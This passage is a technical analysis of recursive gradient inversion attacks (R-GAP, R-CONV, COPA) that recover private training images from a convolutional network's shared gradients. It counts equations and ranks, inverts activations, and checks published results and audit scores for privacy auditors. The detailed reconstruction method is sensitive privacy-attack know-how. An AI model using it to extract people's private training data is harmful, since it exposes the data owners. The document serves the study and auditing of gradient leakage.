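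The same identity makes one of the five equations redundant. A layer with $F$ filters has one such identity for every ordered pair of filters, so $F^2$ of its equations are redundant. The ranks that Chen and Campbell report match this exactly. One of their first layers has six 4×4 filters with stride 2 on a 32×32 colour image, which gives 1,350 weight equations and 288 gradient equations, or 1,638 in total. They report a rank of 1,602, which is lower by $6^2 = 36$.

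The redundant equation is still useful when the data contain errors. If the first entry of the kernel's gradient were 1.1 instead of 1, no input would satisfy all five equations. Least squares would return $(1.05,\,2.025,\,0.025,\,1)$, and the nonzero residual would show that the data contained an error.

### Early and late layers

A layer with $F$ filters of width $k$, $C$ input channels and an output of width $o$ supplies $o^2F$ weight equations, a number that grows with the output size, and $k^2CF$ gradient equations, a number that grows with the input channels. The earlier example, a first layer of twelve 5×5 filters with stride 2 and padding 2 on a 32×32 colour image, can be extended with a second layer of the same kind and a third with stride 1.

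| Layer | Unknown input entries | Weight equations | Gradient equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,072 | 3,072 | 900 |
| Second | 3,072 | 768 | 3,600 |
| Third | 768 | 768 | 3,600 |

Near the image, the weight equations provide most of the constraints because the output is still large and the input has only three channels. In later layers, the images are smaller and have more channels, so most of the constraints come from the gradient equations. Solving for the second layer's input already requires gradient equations, since there are four times as many unknowns as weight equations.

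Eltaras and colleagues present this pattern as a correction of R-GAP, which they say inaccurately reported very few valid gradient equations in convolutional layers. In R-GAP, Zhu and Blaschko wrote only that weight equations far outnumber gradient equations in the layers near the image, which fits the table. Their remark about valid gradient equations compared convolutional layers with fully connected ones.

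The formulas in the R-CONV and R-CONV++ papers undercount the equations. They give $oF$ weight equations, which leaves out one dimension of the image, and $k^2F$ gradient equations, which leaves out the input channels. For the first layer above, they give 192 and 300 instead of 3,072 and 900, so an auditor who used them would judge the layer to be far safer than it is.

### Padding, stride, pooling and ReLU

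Padding adds no unknown inputs, because the observer knows the border is zero. Zhu and Blaschko count each border entry as an unknown with its own equation, which is equivalent. Padding does add outputs. With one zero at each end, the four-entry layer has five outputs, $(-1,-1,2,-1,1)$. The first is $-x_1$, so the weight equations now determine $t$ by themselves.

Padding can be decisive when the number of equations is close to the number of unknowns. For a 32×32 colour image, three 3×3 filters with stride 1 give 2,781 equations without padding, too few for the 3,072 unknowns. Adding one ring of zeros around the image raises the number of equations to 3,153. Chen and Campbell nevertheless left padding out of their tests of COPA on the grounds that it does not play a decisive role.

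Raising the stride from 1 to 2 removes about three quarters of the weight equations but leaves the number of gradient equations unchanged, because the layer has the same weights. In the four-entry layer, a stride of 2 leaves two equations of each kind. One of these four equations is redundant, and the other three are too few to determine the four unknowns in the input.

A stride can also skip part of the input. One of Chen and Campbell's four-layer networks moves a 5×5 kernel two pixels at a time across a 28×28 input without padding, so the kernel never reaches the last row or column. Those 55 entries in each channel appear in no equation, so the pseudo-inverse sets them to zero.

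Average pooling replaces each small block of values, often 2×2, with its mean. As Chen and Campbell note, this is a convolution with fixed weights, so it fits the same framework. But a 2×2 block gives only one weight equation for four unknowns, and no gradient equations because pooling has no weights to train. The pseudo-inverse therefore fills all four places with the mean. The gradient passes back exactly, a quarter to each place, but step 2 also needs the activation's slope at the four original values. If there is no activation between the convolution and the pooling, the observer can merge the two into one linear layer and lose only some weight equations.

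Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block and is much harder to handle. The observer learns the largest of the four values but not its position. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that position, so the observer cannot fill in $\delta$ either, and steps 1 and 2 both fail. Eltaras and colleagues suggest max-pooling as a defence in the R-CONV++ paper but do not test it. According to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, experiments with recursive attacks up to 2022 used only convolutional and fully connected layers. Their results therefore do not carry over to networks with pooling.

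With ReLU, the observer has to delete one weight equation for each zero in $x_{i+1}$, because a zero shows only that the corresponding entry of $z_i$ was zero or negative. ReLU's slope is also zero there, so that position drops out of every gradient equation, but the number of gradient equations stays the same.

With ReLU, the four-entry layer would output $(0,2,0)$ and keep only the equation $x_2-x_3=2$. Its output gradient would have the form $(0,\delta_2,0)$. If $\delta_2$ is not zero, the gradient equations give $x_2=2$ and $x_3=0$, but $x_1$ and $x_4$ appear in no equation. Larger layers can also end up with too few equations. For example, if half the outputs of the first layer in the table are negative before ReLU, 1,536 weight equations remain. Adding the 900 gradient equations gives 2,436, which is too few for 3,072 unknowns. R-CONV uses no weight equations, so it works only where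 the gradient equations suffice by themselves.

### Matrix size and cost

For the first layer in the table, $A$ has 3,972 rows and 3,072 columns. Its 12.2 million entries take up about 49 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, which any laptop can hold, but $A$ grows quickly with image size. Doubling the width and height multiplies the unknowns and the weight equations by four, and hence the entries of $A$ by almost sixteen. Computing a pseudo-inverse by standard methods takes work roughly proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of columns, so the work rises by a factor approaching 64. The next table keeps the same layer and changes only the image.

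| Image | Unknowns | Memory for $A$ | Work relative to 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 49 MB | 1 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 0.65 GB | about 53 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 91 GB | about 90,000 |

*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* states that recovery time grows as the square of the number of pixels, and that this is why recursive attacks had not gone beyond 32×32 images. The size of the matrix does grow as the square, but the time to compute a standard pseudo-inverse grows as the cube. For the R-CONV++ paper, Eltaras and colleagues later ran R-GAP on larger images, of 64×64 and 112×112 pixels, to compare it with their own method.

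R-GAP's speed relative to gradient matching depends on the network. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) notes that a closed-form solution at each layer can save computation. The paper calls each step linear programming, but it is ordinary least squares, which is why a closed form exists. Zhu and Blaschko found R-GAP orders of magnitude faster than DLG. On a desktop processor with 32 GB of memory, Eltaras and colleagues measured an average of 232 seconds per image for R-GAP and 61 seconds for DLG, but they used different networks for the two methods, so the times are not directly comparable. R-GAP ran on CNN6, a six-layer network from the R-GAP paper whose last convolutional layer has 128 filters.

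R-GAP's computation grows with the number of channels as well as pixels, because the weight equations mix the channels and R-GAP has to solve for all of them together. For a layer whose input has 128 channels of 8×8 values, this gives one system with 8,192 unknowns. The gradient equations alone would split into 128 systems of 64 unknowns, all with the same matrix. This is one reason R-CONV needed only about 2.5 seconds in the same comparison, although its network was also easier, with 3 filters instead of 128.

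Much of the time and memory R-GAP needs comes from the way it solves the equations. In the 3,972×3,072 matrix, each weight equation involves at most 75 unknowns and each gradient equation at most 256, so more than 96% of the entries are zero. Iterative least-squares solvers, such as the conjugate gradient method, don't need the whole matrix because they only multiply vectors by $A$ and $A^\top$. Both products are convolutions, so the time to compute them grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The number of iterations rises with the condition number, so a badly conditioned layer could still be slow to solve. Even so, an auditor should not count high resolution as protection just because computing a pseudo-inverse runs out of memory.

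## Using gradient equations alone when the activation cannot be undone

R-GAP loses a weight equation for every negative value that ReLU sets to zero. In the R-CONV paper, Eltaras and colleagues solve for each layer's input from the gradient equations alone. These equations need only the output gradient $\delta$, which an observer can carry back through ReLU without knowing the negative values.

### From one output gradient to the next

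ReLU has slope 0 at −1 and at −50, so a recovered 0 is enough to determine the slope. The method uses this at every layer:

1. Recover the first fully connected layer's input $x$ and compute $W^\top\delta$, as described earlier.
2. Move one layer closer to the image. Read the slopes of that layer's activation from the recovered $x$ and multiply them, entry by entry, by the gradient passed back. The result is that layer's $\delta$.
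3. Arrange $\delta$ into the matrix $K$ and solve $Kx=g$ for the layer's input.
4. If this is the first layer, $x$ is the image. Otherwise compute $W^\top\delta$ and return to step 2.

This bypasses only the layers' outputs before activation, though Eltaras and colleagues describe it as bypassing the layers' outputs. The observer still needs every output after activation to compute the slopes, so a layer that cannot be solved still prevents recovery of the image.

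The four-entry layer from the R-GAP example shows how the method copes with ReLU. Its input is $(1,2,0,1)$, and the kernel $(1,-1)$ gives $(0,2,0)$ after ReLU. That filter alone reveals only the two middle entries. Now add a second filter with the kernel $(1,1)$, whose outputs $(3,2,1)$ are all positive. Suppose the next layer passes back $(3,1,-2)$ for the first filter and $(1,1,2)$ for the second. The slopes are $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, so the output gradients are $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$. The client sends the kernel gradients $(2,0)$ and $(3,4)$, which give

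$$x_2=2,\qquad x_3=0,\qquad x_1+x_2+2x_3=3,\qquad x_2+x_3+2x_4=4.$$

The solution is $(1,2,0,1)$. The observer has recovered the whole input without using the two negative values that ReLU removed.

With real data, the observer rarely recovers a true zero as exactly 0. A recovered value of $10^{-8}$ would give a slope of 1, so the observer has to treat everything below some small threshold as zero. If the threshold sorts the values correctly, small errors in $x$ do not affect the slopes, whereas with a sigmoid they always do.

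Eltaras and colleagues carry $\delta$ back through a convolution by sliding a flipped copy of the kernel over it. When the stride $s$ is greater than 1, this is correct only if the observer first inserts $s-1$ zeros between neighbouring entries of $\delta$. Multiplying $\delta$ by $W^\top$ gives the right answer for any stride.

Eltaras and colleagues also extend the argument to residual networks, in which a skip connection adds a block's input to its output. The observer adds the gradients that return along the two paths and continues as before. Their experiments did not include a residual network.

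### Which activation functions fit

The method works for any activation whose slope follows from its output. Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh qualify along with ReLU, and the R-CONV paper lists several others:

| Activation | Output $x$ | Slope in terms of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Arctan | $\arctan z$ | $1/(1+\tan^2 x)$ |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^z)$ | $1-e^{-x}$ |
| ELU | $z$ if $z\ge0$, otherwise $\alpha(e^z-1)$ | 1 if $x\ge0$, otherwise $x+\alpha$ |

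The first two slopes differ from those that Eltaras and colleagues printed. Their arctan formula has a minus sign instead of a plus, and their softplus formula, $1/(1+\ln(e^x-1))$, gives 1 at $z=0$, where the correct slope is 0.5. They corrected the arctan formula in the R-CONV++ paper but wrote the softplus slope in terms of $z$, so the observer has to calculate $z$ first.

ReLU is the only function in the tables that cannot be inverted. For all the others, an observer can recover $z$ and so use the weight equations as well as the gradient equations.

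GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, cannot be uniquely inverted. SiLU is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, the left-to-right mirror image of the curve that produces twin data, so each output between about −0.278 and 0 has two possible inputs. For example, $z=-2$ and $z\approx-0.74$ both give about −0.238, but the slope is about −0.09 at the first and 0.16 at the second. GELU has the same ambiguity because it also falls below zero, to about −0.17, and then rises again.

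According to Eltaras and colleagues, the failure occurs because these slopes cannot be expressed in terms of the output. Only negative outputs cause this difficulty, because each positive output comes from a single $z$, which the observer can find numerically. But a layer with 100 negative outputs has $2^{100}$ possible combinations of slopes, far too many to try.

### One small system for each channel

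Without weight equations to mix the channels, the observer can solve for each one separately. If $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the input and $g_c$ the gradient of the weights applied to that channel, the equations are

$$M x_c = g_c,\qquad c=1,\dots,C,$$

with the same matrix $M$ each time. The observer computes one pseudo-inverse and applies it to all $C$ channels. $M$ has a column for each pixel and a row for each weight that the $F$ filters apply to one channel. For an input of height $H$ and width $W$ and a kernel of width $k$, the equations can determine the input only if

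$$F k^2 \ge H W.$$

A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels per channel, so the first layer needs at least 41 filters of 5×5 or 114 of 3×3. A 224×224 image needs at least 1,024 filters of 7×7. These numbers are the same for colour images, because each extra channel adds as many unknown pixels and as many equations as the first. In the R-CONV++ paper, Eltaras and colleagues give the required number of filters as width times height divided by "Kernel Size", which must mean the kernel's area. Dividing by its width would give 205 filters of 5×5 for the 32×32 image instead of 41.

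The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a stride above 1 makes the true requirement stricter. With stride 2, each kernel weight multiplies only pixels in every second row and every second column of the input. The pixels therefore split into four groups, according to whether their row and column numbers are odd or even, and each gradient equation involves pixels from only one group. A 5×5 kernel applies nine of its weights to one group, six to each of two others and four to the last. In a 32×32 image each group has 256 pixels, so the last group needs 64 filters instead of 41. A 224×224 image with 7×7 kernels and stride 2 needs 1,394 filters instead of 1,024.

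The three-layer network from the R-GAP example, with twelve 5×5 filters per layer, shows the effect. The last column gives the numbers of equations and pixels in the group with the fewest equations.

| Layer | Pixels per channel | Gradient equations per channel | Group with fewest equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, stride 2 | 1,024 | 300 | 48 equations, 256 pixels |
| Second, stride 2 | 256 | 300 | 48 equations, 64 pixels |
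| Third, stride 1 | 64 | 300 | all pixels in one group |

The second layer has enough gradient equations by the simple count, yet they leave at least 16 unknowns per channel undetermined, or 192 over its twelve input channels. R-GAP could make up the shortfall with weight equations. Even with ReLU, if half of the layer's 768 outputs are positive, they supply 384 weight equations, twice the number missing. R-CONV discards these equations, although a positive ReLU output equals $z$.

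Zeros in $\delta$ can lower the rank further. If ReLU sets a filter's whole output to zero, all $k^2$ of its equations per channel become $0=0$. With 41 filters of 5×5 on a 32×32 image at stride 1, one such filter cuts the equations per channel from 1,025 to 1,000, fewer than the 1,024 unknowns. Zeros can also leave particular pixels out of the equations. If the second filter in the four-entry example had the kernel $(2,-2)$, ReLU would again keep only the middle output. The four equations would then give $x_2$ and $x_3$ twice and would not involve $x_1$ or $x_4$.

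The R-CONV++ paper undercounts equations, which can make a layer look protected when it isn't, because Eltaras and colleagues call a layer protected when its input has more entries than the layer has equations. One example is a layer with 128 input channels of 8×8 and 128 filters of 3×3, with stride 1 and one ring of padding. Its input has 8,192 unknowns, and their formulas give only 1,024 weight equations and 1,152 gradient equations, so the layer appears protected. It actually has 8,192 weight equations and 147,456 gradient equations, which is 1,152 gradient equations for the 64 pixels in each channel.

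### Larger images

Few networks have 1,024 filters in their first layer, so gradient equations alone cannot recover large images. To recover them, Eltaras and colleagues use gradient equations in the late layers and weight equations in the early ones. In the early layers, the observer undoes the activation and solves $Wx=z-b$, where $b$ is the bias, so $\delta$ is no longer needed. The formula Eltaras and colleagues give mistakenly subtracts the bias after applying the inverse of $W$. With a weight of 2, a bias of 1 and an input of 3, the output is 7, but their formula returns 2.5 instead of 3.

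Weight equations suit early layers because the number required does not depend on the image size. An image with four times as many pixels also produces four times as many outputs. Ignoring the edges, the weight equations are numerous enough when

$$F \ge s^2 C.$$

A first layer with stride 2 on a colour image therefore needs 12 filters, whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide. A second such layer would need 48, because it receives 12 channels. The matrix still grows with the image. It takes about 5.7 GB of memory for a 112×112 colour image and 12 filters.

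Eltaras and colleagues tested the combination on ImageNet photographs, using LeNet-ex, a version of LeNet with extra filters. They used gradient equations for the last two convolutional layers and weight equations for the first two. They describe the recovery as near-perfect at 64×64 pixels and report some degradation at 112×112. At both sizes, they judged the images clearly better than R-GAP's. Their evidence is example pictures, with no MSE or PSNR at either size.

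It is unclear why R-GAP did worse. Eltaras and colleagues describe it as using only weight equations, but the published algorithm stacks both weight and gradient equations at every layer, so it includes every equation that the combined method uses. Numerical error might explain the difference, or the comparison may have used a version of R-GAP without the gradient equations.

The switch to weight equations loses R-CONV's main advantage. Eltaras and colleagues restrict their method for larger images, like their method for batches, to fully invertible activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The equations don't require such a strict limit. With ReLU, only positive outputs give weight equations, but a layer with many filters can still have enough of them. For instance, a first layer with 64 filters and stride 2 has 64 outputs for every 12 unknowns in a colour image, so by count, 19% of the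 outputs being positive is enough. With 12 filters, a single zero leaves too few weight equations. An auditor should therefore not treat ReLU as protection for a wide first layer.

### Results against R-GAP

Eltaras and colleagues compared R-CONV with R-GAP on 32×32 colour images from CIFAR-10. The average MSE was $2.88\times10^{-9}$ for R-CONV and 0.0056 for R-GAP. By the usual threshold of $10^{-4}$, only R-GAP's errors are visible.

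These errors, like the times of 2.5 and 232 seconds given earlier, come from different networks. R-CONV ran on CNN6-O, the copy of CNN6 with 3 filters instead of 128 in its last convolutional layer. Eltaras and colleagues present the smaller network as the harder test because it gives fewer equations, but it is also quicker to solve. The reduction to 2.3% of that layer's filters is probably the basis for the paper's claim that an attack can succeed with under 5% of the previously reported equations. If the kernels are 3×3, three filters give 27 equations per channel, enough for an input of up to 5×5.

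The averages cover only the images shown in the paper, which include ReLU runs for both methods. R-GAP loses equations under ReLU, so those runs may have raised its average MSE. The standard deviation of R-GAP's MSE, 0.008, is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few bad recoveries had a large effect. But Zhu and Blaschko themselves measured an MSE of 0.010 for R-GAP on CNN6 with leaky ReLU, so an average this high could occur without ReLU. On LeNet with leaky ReLU, they measured $1.5\times10^{-10}$, lower than anything reported for R-CONV. R-GAP's accuracy depends heavily on the network, and only a test of both methods on the same network could show how much of the difference comes from the method.

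The PSNR values in the same comparison are not reliable. Eltaras and colleagues report 76.7 dB for R-GAP, which would normally mean a practically perfect image, yet they describe its images as visibly worse. R-GAP's MSE of 0.0056 corresponds to 22.5 dB if pixels run from 0 to 1. It corresponds to 70.6 dB if they run from 0 to 255, but then the errors would be invisible. Eltaras and colleagues most likely measured the MSE on the smaller scale and used 255 as the largest pixel value in the PSNR formula, which adds 48 dB. This still does not explain the 150 dB for R-CONV, because its MSE would give about 134 dB.

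A more serious question is how R-CONV recovered the input to the first layer. Eltaras and colleagues explain the notation in their network diagrams using the example of a first convolutional layer with twelve 5×5 filters and stride 2. If this is LeNet's first layer, it gives 300 gradient equations for the 1,024 pixels in each channel, and these equations alone cannot produce the near-exact images they report. They ran R-CONV on LeNet-O, which has even fewer parameters. They say CNN6-O differs from CNN6 in its last convolutional layer, but that change would not help recover the input to the first.

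Adding weight equations could explain the sigmoid results, since twelve filters supply just enough of them, but it would not easily explain the ReLU results. With ReLU, the layer would need at least 2,172 weight equations in addition to the 900 gradient equations, so about 71% of its outputs would have to be positive. Neither the R-CONV paper nor its extension resolves this. For now, the ReLU results are good evidence that the method can work through late layers, but weaker evidence that gradient equations alone can recover a whole image.

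### Are gradient equations few or decisive?

The disagreement between the R-GAP and R-CONV papers over gradient equations largely disappears once the layer is specified. With an output of width $o$, a layer's $k^2CF$ gradient equations outnumber its $o^2F$ weight equations when

$$k^2 C > o^2.$$

Adding filters gives more equations of both kinds but does not change their ratio. A first layer with 7×7 kernels, three input channels and a 112×112 output has about 85 times as many weight equations as gradient equations. A late layer with 3×3 kernels, 512 input channels and a 7×7 output has 94 times as many gradient equations as weight equations.

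The claim in the R-GAP paper about layers near the image therefore holds. In an appendix on residual networks, Zhu and Blaschko also noted that the last layer of a block that shrinks the image has many more gradient equations than the first, because it has more channels. Their comparison with fully connected layers holds at every depth. The first layer of the three-layer example has 900 gradient equations, while its fully connected counterpart would have about 9.4 million. But most of the 9.4 million are redundant, because the rows of that gradient are scaled copies of one another, so the comparison does not show that a convolutional layer has too few equations.

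Eltaras and colleagues are right that gradient equations alone can be enough in late layers, and that ReLU makes them more important there. But in the R-CONV++ paper, they call gradient equations impractical for early layers and use weight equations instead. Zhu and Blaschko had written something similar about those layers.

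## Checking whether a layer's equations determine its input

A pseudo-inverse returns an answer for any layer, even when many inputs fit the equations equally well, so an auditor has to check the rank separately. R-GAP can recover a layer's input only if the rank of the stacked matrix $A$ equals the number of input entries. For R-CONV, the gradient equations alone must have that rank.

### A direction that no equation measures

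The four-entry layer from the R-GAP example has the kernel $(1,-1)$ and the input $(1,2,0,1)$. Its weight equations allow every input of the form $(t,\,t+1,\,t-1,\,t)$, and with the output gradient $(1,0,1)$ the gradient equations gave $t=1$. Suppose the next layer passes back a different gradient, so that $\delta=(1,-2,1)$. The client then sends the kernel gradient $(-3,3)$, and the gradient equations are

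$$x_1-2x_2+x_3=-3,\qquad x_2-2x_3+x_4=3.$$

Substituting the solutions of the weight equations gives $t-2(t+1)+(t-1)=-3$ and $(t+1)-2(t-1)+t=3$. $t$ cancels in both, so the gradient contains no information about it. The entries of $\delta$ and the entries of the kernel each sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every input entry leaves all five equations satisfied. The system has rank 3, and its null space is spanned by $(1,1,1,1)$.

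The pseudo-inverse returns $(0,1,-1,0)$, as it did for the weight equations alone. This is the true input minus its mean. With exact data, the pseudo-inverse always returns the true input minus the part that lies in the null space:

$$\hat{x} = A^{\dagger}A\,x.$$

An auditor who has the image can compute $x-\hat{x}$ to find exactly which part of the input cannot be recovered from a rank-deficient layer. The number of missing directions is a poor measure of how much is lost. In the example, one of four directions is missing, but losing it reduces the squared norm by two thirds, from 6 for the input to 2 for the reconstruction.

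If this layer is the first in the network, no attack can distinguish images of the form $(t,\,t+1,\,t-1,\,t)$ from the gradient alone. They all produce the same output, so all later layers compute the same values and send back the same $\delta$. The whole gradient is identical for all these images, and a search for a matching gradient could end at any of them. If the deficit is in a later layer, it may still be possible to recover that layer's input, because the earlier layers restrict which inputs are possible.

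### Counting the independent equations

The rank is lower than the number of equations, because $F^2$ of the equations in a layer with $F$ filters are redundant. The papers on R-GAP, COPA and R-CONV do not give this formula, but it has a short derivation.

Let $x_{p,a}$ be the input value that lies under kernel weight $a$ when the kernel is at output position $p$. The output of filter $f$ and the weight gradient of filter $h$ are

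$$z_{f,p}=\sum_a w_{f,a}\,x_{p,a},\qquad g_{h,a}=\sum_p \delta_{h,p}\,x_{p,a}.$$

Multiplying the weights of filter $f$ by the gradient of filter $h$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_a w_{f,a}\,g_{h,a}=\sum_{p,a}\delta_{h,p}\,w_{f,a}\,x_{p,a}=\sum_p \delta_{h,p}\,z_{f,p}.$$

The left side combines gradient equations and the right side combines weight equations, and the two are equal for every possible input. This gives one redundancy for each of the $F^2$ ordered pairs of filters, and the redundancies are independent of one another if the filters' kernels are. For a layer with $n$ input entries, $C$ input channels, kernels of width $k$ and an output of width $o$,

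$$\operatorname{rank}(A)\le \min\left(n,\; o^2F+k^2CF-F^2\right).$$

The derivation is for a layer without a bias, but the limit also holds with a bias, because adding one doesn't change the rows of $A$. Zhu and Blaschko find $\mu$ by using a special case of the identity, for the single output of the last layer. They do not subtract the redundancy from their counts.

Chen and Campbell computed the actual ranks for eight small networks on 32×32 colour images, so we can check more than the one layer given earlier. The number in each network's name is its layer count, including the final fully connected layer. The table lists the deficit, which is the number of input entries minus the rank, for every distinct layer where it is above zero.

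| Network and layer | Input entries | Weight equations | Gradient equations | $F^2$ | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 Variant 2, layer 1 | 3,072 | 1,350 | 288 | 36 | 1,470 |
| CNN3 Variant 4, layer 1 | 3,072 | 900 | 27 | 1 | 2,146 |
| CNN3 Variant 1, layer 2 | 5,400 | 588 | 288 | 9 | 4,533 |
| CNN3 Variant 2, layer 2 | 1,350 | 147 | 162 | 9 | 1,050 |
| CNN4 Variant 1, layer 2 | 5,400 | 980 | 480 | 25 | 3,965 |
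| CNN4 Variant 1, layer 3 | 980 | 363 | 240 | 9 | 386 |
| CNN4 Variant 2, layer 2 | 12,544 | 864 | 2,400 | 36 | 9,316 |

In the third row, for example, $588+288-9=867$, which is 4,533 less than 5,400. The formula matches the reported deficit exactly in all seven rows, so the rank equals its upper limit in each.

The correction is small in these networks because they have few filters. But it can change the conclusion for a layer of 1×1 filters, which many networks use to reduce the number of channels. For example, a layer with 40 such filters and an input of 64 channels with 8×8 values each has 4,096 unknowns and 5,120 equations. Because 1,600 of the equations are redundant, the rank is only 3,520 and the deficit is 576.

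### The total number of parameters

A simpler test compares the number of entries in the whole gradient with the number in the image. The survey *SoK* (2024) proves one direction of this test by showing that if the data have more entries than the model has parameters, some pair of different inputs produces the same gradient. It adds that the practical limit on data size is well below the number of parameters.

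In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead consider it highly likely that only one image fits the gradient, because a model usually has far more parameters than an image has pixels. This argument fails for convolutional networks with a narrow first layer. They are right, however, that a noisy recovery does not prove that several images fit, because the search may have stopped too early.

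CNN3 Variant 4, for example, has 47,131 parameters, about 15 times the 3,072 values in the image, and all but 81 are in the fully connected layer. The first layer has a single filter, which reduces the image to 900 outputs. The later gradients depend on the image only through those 900 numbers, and the first layer's own gradient adds 27 more. One of these 927 numbers is redundant, which leaves 2,146 directions in which the image can change without changing the gradient. None of the four methods that Chen and Campbell tried on this network recovered the image accurately.

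Fan, Wang and colleagues extend a uniqueness theorem for fully connected layers to convolutional ones because a convolution is a special kind of fully connected layer. Lixin Fan and colleagues did the same in 2020. Zhu and Blaschko's objection that a convolution's gradient contains only sums over positions applies to both.

### Virtual constraints

When a layer's output has more entries than its input, the output entries cannot all vary freely. They form the unknown input to the next layer, so that input must satisfy equations beyond those given by the next layer's weights and gradient. Zhu and Blaschko call these extra equations virtual constraints.

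They are easiest to derive when the activation function leaves its input unchanged. Suppose the preceding layer has $m$ inputs and $n>m$ outputs, and its weight matrix has rank $m$. Reorder the outputs so that the first $m$ rows, $W_+$, form an invertible matrix, and call the remaining rows $W_-$. Then

$$z_+=W_+x,\qquad z_-=W_-x=W_-W_+^{-1}z_+.$$

The first $m$ outputs therefore determine the other $n-m$. Since $z$ is also the next layer's input, that input must satisfy

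$$V z=0,\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}W_-W_+^{-1} & -I\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $n-m$ linear equations. With an invertible activation $\sigma$, they become $V\sigma^{-1}(x_i)=0$, where $x_i$ is the next layer's input. These equations are no longer linear in $x_i$, so R-GAP leaves them out.

The four-entry layer shows the effect if its input is padded with a zero at each end. The layer then has five outputs, $(-1,-1,2,-1,1)$. Its one virtual constraint is that the five outputs sum to zero for any input. With a leaky ReLU that halves negative values, the next layer receives $(-0.5,-0.5,2,-0.5,1)$.

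Suppose this next layer also has the kernel $(1,-1)$, no padding, and an output gradient that sums to zero. Its own equations then determine its input only up to a constant. The pseudo-inverse returns the true input minus its mean of 0.3, which is $(-0.8,-0.8,1.7,-0.8,0.7)$. Undoing the leaky ReLU gives values that sum to $-2.4$, so this candidate violates the virtual constraint. This sum increases with the constant added to every entry of the candidate, so only one constant, 0.3, makes it zero and restores the true input.

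If an observer ignores the constraint, the error carries over to the layer one step closer to the image. The weight equations there have an exact solution only if the five outputs sum to zero, but the observer's outputs sum to $-2.4$, so least squares leaves a residual. A large residual at one layer can therefore mean that the recovery went wrong at the layer after it.

The most direct test uses CNN6-d, a network that Zhu and Blaschko built for this purpose. It is CNN6 with fewer filters in the second convolutional layer, so one layer has too few equations unless the virtual constraints are counted. On CIFAR-10, the change raised R-GAP's MSE from 0.010 to 1.4, but DLG's only from 0.050 to 0.053. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, R-GAP's error grew about 47-fold and DLG's about threefold. DLG compares gradients of the whole network, so every image it tries automatically satisfies the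 virtual constraints.

The same reasoning gives a quick way to judge a later layer that is rank-deficient. Its input may have thousands of entries, but if they are all computed from one image, there are at most as many unknowns as values in the image. A layer whose equations have a rank below that number cannot determine the image by itself. If the rank is higher, the image may be recoverable even though the layer is rank-deficient. Eltaras and colleagues do not allow for this in their rule for when a layer is protected.

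### R-GAP's rank analysis index

Zhu and Blaschko combine the three kinds of equations in one number per layer, the rank analysis index:

$$\text{RA-}i=|x_i|-|W_i|-|z_i|-|\mathcal{V}_i|.$$

The terms are the numbers of input entries, weights, outputs and virtual constraints. A positive index means that the layer has too few equations for full recovery, and a negative index means that it has enough, provided they are independent. A network's index is the largest index among its layers, which is that of the worst-constrained layer.

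They approximate the number of virtual constraints by adding up contributions from all the earlier layers:

$$|\mathcal{V}_i|\approx\sum_{n=1}^{i-1}\Big[\max(|z_n|-|x_n|,0)-\max(|x_n|-|z_n|-|W_n|,0)\Big].$$

The first term counts the constraints that arise where a layer expands its input, and the second subtracts those that a later deficit uses up. The result can be negative. For the third layer of CNN4 Variant 1 it is $-1612$, which an auditor should replace with zero. The paper states that layers near the image usually have a smaller index because they have fewer virtual constraints, but this is a sign error, since by the definition fewer constraints make the index larger.

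Zhu and Blaschko compared the index with the error of recovered CIFAR-10 images for five networks.

| Index | Worst-constrained layer | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| −484 | No layer lacks equations | $4.2\times10^{-9}$ |
| 405 | Near the image | 0.056 |
| 405 | Near the image | 0.063 |
| −208 | In the middle, with enough virtual constraints | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| 316 | In the middle, with too few virtual constraints | 0.013 |

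The sign of the index separates the two good recoveries from the three poor ones. The two networks with an index of 405 differ in size, but the larger one's additional parameters did not help because they were in later layers. The fourth network's result supports including virtual constraints, since counting only the layer's own equations would have wrongly predicted failure.

The evidence that a larger positive index means a larger error is much weaker. It rests on the difference between 316 and 405, and those networks also differ in where the deficit occurs. A deficit near the image might increase the error more than one of the same size in the middle of the network.

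An attack can also fail when the index is negative. Zhu and Blaschko calculated an index of about −14,000 for a trained ResNet-101, a residual network with 101 layers, yet a gradient-matching attack on it had an MSE of 0.96. They therefore describe the index as an upper bound on the risk. That description is too strong for a positive index, because an incomplete recovery can still show a recognisable picture.

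### A score weighted by position

Chen and Campbell proposed a different score, $c(\mathcal{M})$, for a network $\mathcal{M}$ with $d$ convolutional layers:

$$c(\mathcal{M})=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{d-(i-1)}{d}\,\big(\operatorname{rank}(A_i)-n_i\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of entries in the input of layer $i$. The score is zero if every layer has full rank and negative otherwise, and a more negative score is supposed to mean a safer network. The first layer has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of $1/d$, because later layers are unlikely to make up for information lost at the first. The score uses the actual rank instead of the number of equations, so it includes the $F^2$ correction automatically.

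It omits virtual constraints because Chen and Campbell argue that these become redundant if one solves the equations of all layers jointly, and report that including them helped very little.

The first reason is correct, but it does not justify leaving the virtual constraints out of a score built from separate layers. A joint solution satisfies these constraints because it requires each layer's input to be the previous layer's output, but R-GAP does not solve the layers jointly. Chen and Campbell's own method corrects each layer by gradient matching, but it uses only the gradients from that layer onward, so only the first layer's correction involves the whole network.

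The evidence for the second reason is weak. *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2021) added the virtual constraints to COPA and compared it with R-GAP on four versions of CNN3. Only two of these versions have virtual constraints. In Variant 3, the second layer already has full rank, so there is nothing left to improve. In Variant 1, the first layer expands 3,072 values to 5,400, which gives 2,328 virtual constraints, enough to cover only about half of the deficit of 4,533.

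The condition in that paper's algorithm is also reversed. As printed, the algorithm adds the virtual constraints only when the preceding layer's rank equals its number of outputs, and in that case no such constraints exist. If the code followed the printed version, the experiment never used virtual constraints.

### Testing both scores on the same networks

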